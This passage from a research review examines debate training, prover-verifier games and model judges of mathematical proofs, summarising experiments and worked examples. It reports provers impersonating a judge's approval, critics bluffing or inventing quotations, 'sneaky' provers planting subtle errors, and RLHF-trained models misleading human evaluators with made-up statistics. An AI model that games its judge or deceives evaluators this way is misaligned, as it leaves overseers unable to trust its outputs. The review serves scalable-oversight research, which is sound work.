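The team tracked the quality of the judge's rulings with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge that is always right, 0 for one that does no better than chance, and −1 for one that is always wrong:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

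TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct answers it rejects. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that accepts 70 of these and 5 of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 90% and a coefficient of 0.73. If the prover learns to fool the judge, and the judge then accepts 74 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones, accuracy falls only to 79%, but the coefficient drops to 0.34. A judge that starts rejecting too many correct answers also gets a lower coefficient. The team treated a falling coefficient as the sign of judge hacking.

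Without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily. The prover's rewards kept rising, but its accuracy on new problems peaked and then declined. With a critic, the coefficient remained stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

The peaks were close together, at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with the answer key. Before rounding, debate gained 2.11 percentage points over the prover without a critic, and the answer key gained 4.67. The first gain is 45% of the second, which is the share of the gap that the team says debate recovered.

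That percentage reflects a difference of only two points, based on three runs without a critic, four with one, and a single run with the answer key. The team calculated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was truly higher, but acknowledged that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

The difference after the peak matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall. A method that stays near its peak accuracy is therefore more useful than one that peaks and then declines. Slower learning may explain part of this difference, though, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions.

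Two simpler remedies did worse than doing nothing. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions sped up hacking, apparently because the judge's preference depended on things other than correctness. Making the prover write short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, lowered its peak accuracy and made the later decline worse.

### What the prover learned without a critic

Without a critic, the prover learned to add remarks declaring its solution sound, written in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

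One problem describes a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. During the day, the boss adds nine letters to the pile, one at a time and in order. At lunch, a colleague learns only that letter 8 has been typed. In how many orders might the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch?

The prover counted 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, because each of letters 1 to 7 either is or isn't still in the pile, and it always placed letter 9 first after lunch. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or the boss may deliver it at any point in the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, and summing over all the possible piles gives 704.

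After its answer, the prover added several paragraphs in which its imaginary critic found no flaws. The real judge retraced the argument, repeated the assumption about letter 9 and accepted 128. The judge plainly failed here, because anyone who asked when letter 9 arrived would have found the mistake.

The team also repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems. Learning from the answer key then carried over to new problems much less well, while learning to win the judge's approval carried over only slightly less well. The team thinks this is because a judge makes much the same mistakes on every problem, while mathematical skill is more specific to each problem.

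If that is right, this kind of training is also unlikely to produce obfuscated arguments. A prover can earn rewards throughout training with a single trick that fools the judge on every problem. While that trick still works, training puts little pressure on the prover to learn obfuscation, which requires constructing a new long argument with one hidden flaw for each problem.

### What the critic learned

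The impersonation disappeared when the game included a critic. The prover still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem faulty, but the critic could object.

This worked well in one debate from about two thirds of the way through training. The problem asked for the smallest possible value of a product built from ratios of three positive numbers. The prover treated the ratios as the roots of a cubic equation, then applied a condition that holds for every cubic with three real roots but also for some with only one. Its answer came from a cubic with only one real root, so no three positive numbers could produce it.

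The critic explained this in four sentences, and the judge rejected the solution. The prover's answer was about 15.86 and the true minimum is about 15.97, so the judge could hardly have noticed the error from the number alone.

The critic's other main strategy was to quibble about wording, for example by asking whether a problem was about real or complex numbers. This sometimes won it a few of the eight rulings but rarely most of them. Early in training, the critic often admitted that a solution was correct. Later it almost never did, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. Its reward depended only on the prover losing, although it was instructed to be honest.

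All of these results depended on limiting each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. In earlier runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge treated length as a sign of quality. The prover's accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

The judge erred in the critic's favor. Nearly two thirds of the prover's answers were correct when training began, so a judge that rejected almost everything must have rejected many correct solutions. An obfuscated argument would instead lead the judge to accept an incorrect solution.

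The team concluded that debate training probably produces judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players. But a word limit also restricts honest critics. A hundred words were enough to explain the mistake about the cubic but might not be enough to explain a subtle error in a long solution. A critic that found such an error could still lose, partly because of the word limit.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton are willing to accept a critic that lies. They compare it to a defence lawyer arguing the case as strongly as possible, and note that they would keep only the prover's solutions after training. The critic's tactics still matter if they displace real criticism. When the team weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to under 50 words, the critic mostly bluffed, making up quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the prover had misread the problem.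 Nearly all of its valid objections concerned copying errors.

The experiment is also limited because the judge was instructed to rule on the final answer. A prover that reached the right answer through bad reasoning still won, so training did nothing to discourage such flaws, however well hidden they were.

The rule also made it harder for the critic to use real flaws against an answer. After the critic shows that a step is wrong, the judge still has to decide whether the answer is wrong too. That may require solving the problem from scratch, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

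### A critic that knew the right verdict

The critic's progress stalled fairly early, so the team tested whether it could do better. They kept the prover fixed and used the answer key to reward the critic. In one version, the critic only had to say whether the solution was correct, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, it was rewarded when the judge reached the right verdict, and it made slow progress.

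The team suspects that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change, either of which would be a failure of the judge. But a critic would also struggle to persuade the judge if it could detect a wrong answer, perhaps by solving the problem itself, without being able to locate the error in the solution. An honest debater faces the same difficulty against an obfuscated argument. The team did not study these transcripts in detail, so both explanations remain possible.

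In another set of runs, the researchers told the prover to plant one subtle mistake and defend a wrong answer. At first, it drew conclusions that its own working did not support, and sometimes mentioned that it was supposed to be wrong. As training went on, it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems correctly, reaching about the same peak accuracy as in the ordinary runs.

The team guesses that a correct solution was the easier way to win. That is encouraging for problems the prover can solve, but the experiment doesn't show what a prover would learn to do on problems it can't solve, where honesty isn't rewarded.

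### Critics that condemn every solution

In an experiment published online in 2026, another group trained copies of Qwen3-30B to debate before a much smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B. Each training step had 512 debates on the harder problems in MATH, a widely used set of competition questions. In the longer version of the game, the prover wrote a solution, the critic attacked it, the prover replied, and the critic had the last word.

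After about 50 steps, the judge began to agree with the answer key much less often, mainly because it was rejecting correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotional language. In some debates it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then declared it wrong in the final statement, when the prover could no longer reply. These tactics took longer to mislead a stronger judge, the same Qwen model as the debaters.

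Even so, the prover's accuracy kept rising, presumably because correct solutions still did slightly better than wrong ones on average, which gave it enough to learn from. With the weak judge, the prover's final accuracy under debate was between the results of training without a critic and training on the answer key. With the stronger judge, the methods gave similar results. The group reported only one run of each method, so the ranking is tentative.

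In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind team argues that the Qwen model in this experiment had nearly mastered the problems before training, which they think is why the other group limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (a few hundred words). Their own model still had a lot to learn about solving problems and criticising solutions. Different word limits and turn orders may also explain why one judge held up and the other didn't. In both experiments, the critic was most successful at talking the judge out of correct answers. Neither team described a wrong solution that beat a critic because its flaw was too hard to find.

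### Selecting arguments instead of training them

Training runs are expensive, and it is hard to tell afterwards which part of the debate game produced the result. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used selection instead of training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some versions, 20 replies to each critique. This took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500 per question. For each exchange, the judge, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

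The researchers could then calculate what would happen if each side chose its most successful argument from a random sample. If the solutions are ranked by score from 1 (worst) to N (best), the solution ranked *r* is the best of *n* random draws with probability (*r*/N)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/N)ⁿ. With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite is selected 2% of the time from a single draw and 18% of the time from ten draws, so larger samples stand in for more training. They could also vary the two sides separately, for example by making the prover choose from 20 solutions while the critic used its first attempt.

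The experiment used 28 questions that Sonnet 4.6 usually got wrong but sometimes got right. They came from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (mathematical theorems to prove in Lean). Without a critic, choosing the judge's preferred solutions lowered accuracy on the programming problems but raised it by about 20 percentage points on the grid puzzles. Adding a critic reversed the decline on the programming problems. Letting the prover reply raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs.

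However, choosing the most effective critiques did not help significantly more than just having a critic. A reader who reanalysed the data found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped much more than picking the harshest one. The DeepMind team had found nearly the opposite in its early runs, where a critic that did not train alongside the prover was no better than no critic.

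The two findings may be compatible. A prover that trains for thousands of steps against a fixed critic can learn which flaws that critic misses, but picking one of 20 solutions gives the prover little chance to learn this. Selection also works on one question at a time, so it cannot reward a trick for being useful on every question. The study was also small, and the researchers say they could not have detected a modest benefit from better critiques.

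Two of the published transcripts show how a critic can miss a flaw it could have found. In one problem, the program has to calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point on a network of equal arms that meet in the middle. Sonnet guessed a formula from a single worked example.

A weak critique tested the formula on two arms of length one and calculated that the answer was 6, which matched the formula's result. A stronger critique tested the same case but calculated 4 and concluded that the formula was wrong. The judge then gave the program no chance of being correct.

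The right answer is 5, because the walker needs one step to reach the first tip and an average of four more to reach the second. So the formula was wrong and the verdict was right, but the winning critique contained an arithmetic mistake. When the reward depends on persuading the judge, a critic benefits from any number that contradicts the solution, even a wrong one.

In the other problem, even the best critiques could not show that the program failed. The program had to find the cheapest mix of two kinds of machine for a given amount of work. Its search method works only if the cost falls to a single lowest point and then rises. The critic correctly objected that the cost might not follow this pattern. But the program gave the right answer on every example the critic tried, so the critic could only claim that some other example would make the program fail.

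This is a critic failure, though it sounds like the honest debater's predicament in 2020. Suppose one machine handles 10 items for 10 yen, another handles 3 items for 2 yen, and the factory has 13 items. Five of the smaller machines are enough and cost 10 yen, but the program picks one machine of each kind, for 12 yen. Anyone who ran the program on small random inputs and compared the results with a full search would soon find a case like this.

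The researchers made such failures more likely by turning off the debaters' private reasoning to save money. This meant a critic had to work out its objections in front of the judge. It often raised and withdrew several objections before finding a real flaw, and the researchers suspect that the judge had stopped trusting the critic by then.

### Training prover-estimator debate

None of these experiments used rules designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models on such rules. They used prover-estimator debate, in which the estimator assigns probabilities to the prover's subclaims and the prover bets against them. The questions came from QuALITY, and the estimator could read the story. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, decided whether the last subclaim in each debate was true.

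In the main runs, both sides were versions of Llama with 1 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 60% over about 100 rounds of training. The prover's behaviour barely changed, and on average it lost points. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to train.

Guan and Hou call this a structural failure. They share Resolution's reasonable concern that training may never find the honest strategy. They also argue that their results are not just a consequence of using small models, but their experiment is poor evidence for this.

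The prover hardly trained. It updated only once every five rounds, for 100 rounds, and the training method penalised it for moving away from its starting point. One would expect it to change little under those conditions, even if the game's incentives were perfect.

The models also seem to have been too weak for the task. In the transcript Guan and Hou publish, the prover's subclaims have little to do with the claims they are supposed to support. The estimator gives almost every subclaim a probability near 50%, even though it can read the story. A prover cannot benefit from an estimator's mistakes until it can write subclaims that are relevant to the question.

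The estimator's training also differed from the theory, in which its score is the reverse of the prover's. Guan and Hou instead trained it to match true-or-false labels from the larger models. They report that those labels were noisy, so the failure may be due more to the labels than to the game.

Guan and Hou list most of these problems among their limitations, along with two that matter more here. They kept the debates shallow, which ruled out the long chains of dependent subclaims where obfuscation could arise, and they had no measure of obfuscation. They acknowledge that their models failed to learn even when nobody was trying to hide a flaw. To show a structural failure, they would need models that can already break a question into sensible parts and estimate the answers fairly well, but that still don't improve with much longer training. They propose building up to this in stages, adding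 debates with deliberately hidden flaws only after the models have learned to play the game.

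## Models trained or told to defend wrong solutions

In Google DeepMind's runs without a critic, the prover easily learned to fool a verifier that never changed. In other experiments without an opponent, researchers trained the verifier alongside the prover, had people do the checking, or told the prover to defend a wrong answer.

### How a prover-verifier game works

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model at OpenAI to solve grade-school maths problems in a way that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. They call a solution legible if a reader can follow it well enough to spot any errors. The larger model was rewarded for solutions that the verifier rated as convincing, which had to be correct when it played a "helpful" role and wrong when it played a "sneaky" one.

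Each round of training had three steps:

1. A fresh verifier learned to score solutions, using equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones labelled from the answer key.
2. A fresh copy of the prover trained in both roles against that verifier, which no longer changed.
3. The new prover's solutions, including the sneaky ones, joined the examples for the next verifier.

Suppose V′ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the problem in the same role. In the main experiment, the prover's reward was:

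- V′, if the score was above average and the solution suited the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky)
- −V′, if the score was above average but the solution did not suit the role
- −1, if the score was average or lower

A different reward, which prioritised fitting the role over convincing the verifier, worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise style instead of errors. In the main experiment, a small classifier could tell the roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but performed at about chance throughout the last round.

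### Whether the verifier caught up

The verifier became harder to fool. With each round, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones. The two roles shared one model, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate provers only to attack the verifier, using three kinds of attack. After the first round, none of the attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier built with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Against a verifier built with a thousandth, two of the three continued to work until the fifth and last round.

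A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from one round to the next. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, and they couldn't rule out badly chosen training settings. Both are simpler explanations than flaws that a verifier of equal size can't find.

The flaws were elementary. In one late example, two flatmates split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon covers 400 square feet. The sneaky prover divided 1,150 by 400, got 3.25 instead of 2.875, rounded up to four gallons and concluded that each flatmate owed $100. Three gallons are enough, so each owes $75.

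Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones tended to contain a single small mistake. When GPT-4 rated short portions of each solution, the average rating rose over the rounds, but the rating of the worst portion stayed very low. GPT-4 belongs to the same family as the prover, so a comparable model could find the flaw. Training made the flaws rarer, but a checker can read every step of a solution that is only a few lines long.

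### What people noticed in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues also gave human contractors 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. As training continued, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those from the model before training, although the trained model solved many more problems.

The contractors' accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell from round to round but remained fairly high. This result comes from a pilot that the researchers describe as potentially flawed, and the contractors had only 45 seconds. Someone who misses a division error in that time might well catch it with a calculator and another minute.

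A prover can also become hard to check without any reward for deception. The researchers trained another copy only to reach correct answers, with no verifier. It began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. People judged them more slowly and less accurately, especially on problems the model often got wrong.

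### The accuracy cost of legible solutions

Training for legibility made the prover less accurate than training for correct answers alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give the original accuracies as 60% with legibility training and 80% with training for correctness alone. They tried to close this gap by dividing the work between two models. A solver learned only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrote its solution in a form that a small verifier could check, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator was given the correct answer so that it could avoid it, and it wrote convincing solutions with wrong answers.

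| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Standard prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

Accuracy hardly changed because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee did not test whether people can check the rewritten solutions, which matters more. They report only that the solutions generally became shorter and better organised. The solver got 43% of the problems wrong, and a faithful translator has to write up those wrong answers too, so the method helps only if readers can see what is wrong with them.

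The models were also small and old. The solver and translator were Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier had 1.5 billion. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their version of the standard game may have done badly partly because its prover could not reason before writing its solution. The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second of two rounds than in the first, which agrees with the earlier result. Kim and Lee did not try a verifier as large as the translator, so their experiment can't show whether such a model would have found the flaws.

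### Training on human approval

Kirchner and colleagues rewarded their prover for being wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether a model would learn to mislead people without such a reward. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually with a second model that predicts the ratings.

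In one task, which used QuALITY stories, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. 35 freelancers, who could read the story, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test inputs.

For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human verdicts from Khan and colleagues' experiments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. They meant this to imitate people, who wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

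| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model was hardly more accurate after training, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. The false acceptance rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions cannot explain the increase. Evaluators made no less effort either, using the full three minutes on the stories both times and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540).

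Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Those models did become more accurate, and their wrong answers fooled people much less often. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused most of the problem.

The evaluators could have found many of these flaws with more time or better tools. One wrong program passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the tests in the benchmark. A few more varied inputs would very likely have exposed it. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests. When answering questions about a text, the model sometimes invented evidence. In a question about open-access publishing, it supported the wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. A search of the article would have shown that those figures weren't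 there.

The team also tried a probe, a small classifier meant to detect signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. A similar method had almost perfectly detected bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. Here, the probe did little better than guessing. That would make sense if the model did not internally represent its programs as wrong, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

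### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code cut each story to a few hundred words. They had GPT-4o compare the short and full versions, and it rated 86% to 88% of the questions as no longer answerable from the text. The reward models received none of the story. A model trained this way can learn to sound right even though it cannot learn which answer is right. In a rerun of the original training, the model settled on one option, A or B, and chose it about 98% of the time.

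They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, Llama 3.1, which reasoned before answering. This time both Llama 3.1 and the reward model could read the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

Chandna and colleagues attribute all of the reward hacking in this setting to the missing text, but one of their runs counts against that. When they cut the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the added reasoning must have made some difference. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the models for the other two settings. About 30% of the programming problems were also too long for the model's input, but they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if such faults explained most of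 the effect there.

A forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that popular training software often cuts long texts and that companies with less computing power may still have this problem. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They also note that judges in earlier debates couldn't read the story either, but those judges could see which quotations were genuine, and in debates they also heard from an opponent.

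The human error rates are still valid, because the evaluators had the text and accepted the wrong answers anyway. But the critique casts doubt on how often ordinary training would produce a model like this one. It also makes it less likely that the story arguments were obfuscated, because a model that has not seen the relevant part of a story usually cannot know that its answer is false, and a model of the same ability with the full story could look for the evidence.

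### Deliberately wrong answers to graduate-level questions

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports a stress test from September 2026 with much newer models. It used GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the prover and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was the verifier. The procedure came from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026). The prover gives an answer supported by three to five subclaims, and the verifier accepts it, rejects it or challenges the weakest subclaim, for up to 12 turns.

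In the stress test, the prover received the right answer but had to defend a wrong one. The verifier, which was not told this, accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%) when the prover had simple instructions and in 18 of 198 (9.1%) when it was told to be more strategic. If both kinds of prover were equally likely to get a wrong answer accepted, a gap at least this large would appear about 31% of the time (p = 0.307).

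Haiku rejected most of these defences. The 95% confidence intervals for its failure rate run from about 3.5% to 10% against the simple prover and from about 6% to 14% against the strategic one. The test was too small to show whether strategy helped, because it would have needed roughly 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three percentage points. Neither prover had been trained against Haiku, so the results also don't show what effect such training would have. The failure rate could be much higher against a prover that was better at deceiving Haiku.

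An exact paired test on 12 and 18 acceptances gives the p-value of 0.307 only if the verifier accepted wrong answers to three questions in both runs and to 24 others in only one. If certain questions reliably allowed a wrong answer that Haiku could not fault, we would expect more overlap. This is only weak evidence against such questions, because the prover may have defended different wrong options in the two runs.

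A high rejection rate is also less impressive if the verifier rejects many correct answers. In ordinary runs with the same two models, where Sonnet was meant to answer correctly, Haiku accepted only 101 of 151 correct first answers without a change. It accepted 7 of 47 wrong ones, or 15%, which is a higher rate than for Sonnet's deliberately wrong answers. This is probably because the unintended mistakes came from questions that were hard for both models, while the deliberate ones covered all 198 questions, including easy ones.

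On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and only 25% of its correct ones. Sedoc and colleagues attribute such failures to the verifier's lack of necessary knowledge. Stronger models did better, but with GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, Gemini still accepted 37% of wrong first answers, compared with 73% of correct ones. The wrong answers were unintentional, and the verifier may simply have shared some of the prover's false beliefs.

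The experiment used only Haiku as the verifier, so it is unknown whether a verifier as capable as Sonnet would have rejected the 30 successful lies. Sonnet's first answers were right on 151 of the 198 questions, so a second copy of Sonnet could probably have rejected many of the lies by solving the problems itself. It might still have been unable to say which subclaim was false, and the verdicts alone aren't enough to tell how often that would happen.

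## How well language models catch flaws in proofs

A verifier can sometimes reject a wrong multiple-choice answer by solving the problem itself. This works less well for proofs, because two correct proofs of a theorem may have little in common, and a proof can be wrong even if the theorem is true. The verifier therefore has to follow the argument. One bad step can also invalidate a whole proof, so proofs are the closest material in current benchmarks to the fragile arguments from 2020.

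### Why a proof is harder to check than an answer

A program can compare a final answer with an answer key, but a match is weak evidence that the reasoning is valid. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had people read the solutions behind models' correct answers to competition problems. When they counted only answers with a valid proof, accuracy fell by about 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and almost 30% for OpenAI's o3. The two models had scored about the same on final answers alone.

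The errors can be small. In one proof from the collection, DeepSeek's R1 had to show that a certain sum is at least 2. It showed that the sum is at least 3 − S/3, where S is another quantity, and that S is at least 3, then concluded that the sum is at least 2. Both inequalities are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because a larger S makes 3 − S/3 smaller. A reader who only tries S = 3 gets 2 and misses the error.

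A grader also has to decide how much a proof may leave out. A step can be true but need more justification than the proof gives, and competent graders can disagree about how much is enough.

### Where the labels come from

No program can reliably grade a proof in ordinary language, so benchmarks depend on people. The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 problems, mostly from school olympiads. Thirteen judges graded them over four weeks and found 43% correct. All the judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stages of selection for it. They could consult an official solution if one existed. After the first few hundred proofs, they also saw o4-mini's list of possible flaws in each proof, but not its verdict. The judges agreed with o4-mini's verdicts about as often before this change as after, so the lists do not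 seem to have biased them.

For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems, and 52 annotators graded each of the 1,860 steps. A solution took 90 minutes to grade on average and another 63 minutes to review. The annotators graded strictly, counting a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or used a theorem without meeting its conditions. By this standard, 158 of the 200 solutions contained at least one wrong step.

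Dekoninck and colleagues were more lenient and accepted proofs with minor omissions. This difference in strictness affects what the results mean, because a model that accepts a "flawed" proof has sometimes identified the gap and classified it as harmless.

### Model judges against human graders

Dekoninck and colleagues set aside 292 proofs to test models as judges. The table shows how often some of the models agreed with the human label.

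| Judge | Single verdict | Majority of five verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |

Two people grading the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, and GPT-5 agreed with a human grader about as often. Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that the best models judge proofs at a human level.

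A judge can get a fairly good score on this test without following any mathematics, though. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) tests a rule that accepts a proof only if it isn't about triangles and contains a line of three hyphens. The rule agreed with the human labels 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1 did. It works because models often get geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which write more of the correct proofs, often separate sections with hyphens. A small classifier that saw only a numerical summary of each text reached 75%, more than Claude Sonnet 4 did with a single verdict. We can't tell from GPT-5's score whether it relies on such clues.

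Gains from training raise the same doubt. Dekoninck and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on their human labels, and its agreement with human judgments rose from 71% to 84%. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3-30B, on the same collection. Of the proofs it accepted from a separate olympiad set, 54% were correct, up from 23% before training. They then tested it on problems with known numerical answers, where a judge gains nothing from recognising the author or the topic. Of the solutions it accepted, 63% had the right answer, up only from 60%, a difference that could be chance. They suspect that the model had mostly learned to notice signs of a poor proof, such as missing justifications, rather than to reason better about the mathematics.

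Models are also poor at judging their own proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 each judged their own less accurately than other models' proofs, and o3's agreement with the human graders fell to 77% on its own proofs. Debates between two copies of one model probably share this weakness. But if a copy misses an error that a different model of similar ability catches, the copy is a poor critic and the error is not obfuscated.

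Checking would matter less if models reliably indicated when they could not solve a problem. Among more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, Dekoninck and colleagues found only 114 that acknowledged the failure. All but five of these came from o3, but most of o3's incorrect solutions were still presented as finished proofs.

In more than 15 solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited problem G8 from the 2004 IMO shortlist, always at a point where the argument seemed to have stalled. The citation was often irrelevant. G8 is a geometry problem, but one of the solutions citing it is about contestants queuing outside a restaurant. The citation looks like support for the missing step, but a reader can look it up in a minute and see that it isn't.

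### Forty-eight wrong proofs

Mahdavi and colleagues hoped to use GPT-5 to grade proofs automatically. They took problems 5 and 6 from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, two of the hardest in the contest, and collected 24 proofs of each by gpt-oss, a much weaker model. Every proof contained a critical error, but GPT-5 accepted seven of the 48, even with its reasoning set to high. Its accuracy was therefore about 85%, although the paper reports 87.2%. Giving GPT-5 a correct solution for comparison did not fix the problem, and neither did taking the majority of five verdicts.

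With so few proofs, the actual rate of false acceptance could be between about 7% and 27%. Even that range is too narrow if proofs of the same problem tend to share errors.

One of the seven shows what GPT-5 missed. For a whole number *n*, take the binomial coefficients from C(*n*, 0) to C(*n*, *n*), raise each to the power *k*, add them up and divide by *n* + 1. The problem asks which values of *k* always give a whole number. The answer is the even ones. The proof correctly shows that odd values fail, then argues as follows that even values work:

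1. The sum equals the number of grids of zeros and ones with *n* rows and *k* columns in which every column contains the same number of ones.
2. Place the rows of a grid around a circle with *n* + 1 positions, and put a star in the position left over.
3. Each circle can be turned to give *n* + 1 different arrangements, so the total number of arrangements is divisible by *n* + 1.
4. There are as many arrangements as grids, so the number of grids is divisible by *n* + 1 too.

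The last step is false. Turning the circle moves the star but leaves the grid unchanged, so there are *n* + 1 arrangements for every grid. When *n* and *k* are both 2, there are 6 grids and 18 arrangements. The number of arrangements is divisible by 3 only because the construction multiplied the number of grids by 3.

GPT-5 called this part of the proof clear. It could have found the mistake by counting that small case or by checking where the four steps use the fact that *k* is even. They never use it, so if the argument worked, it would also work for odd *k*, which the first half of the same proof rules out. With *k* = 1 and *n* = 2, for example, the sum is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which is not divisible by 3.

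This is a judge failure. The proof also doesn't meet the 2020 definition of obfuscation, because its conclusion is true. That may partly explain why a correct solution didn't help, since GPT-5 counted the matching conclusion in the proof's favour. Reference solutions also made little difference in the Open Proof Corpus. Adding one changed judges' accuracy by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

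### When correct proofs are rare

Whether a judge can be relied on if it accepts 15% of wrong proofs depends on how many of the proofs it checks are correct. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs of hard problems and 5% are correct. A judge that accepts 90% of correct proofs and 15% of wrong ones would accept 45 of the 50 correct proofs and about 142 of the 950 wrong ones, so only 24% of the accepted proofs would be correct.

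In general, if *p* is the share of proofs that are correct, *r* the share of correct proofs the judge accepts and *w* its false acceptance rate, the share of accepted proofs that are correct is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

If half the proofs were correct, 86% of those the same judge accepted would be correct. If only 5% were correct, the judge would have to accept fewer than 5% of the flawed proofs for most of its accepted proofs to be correct.

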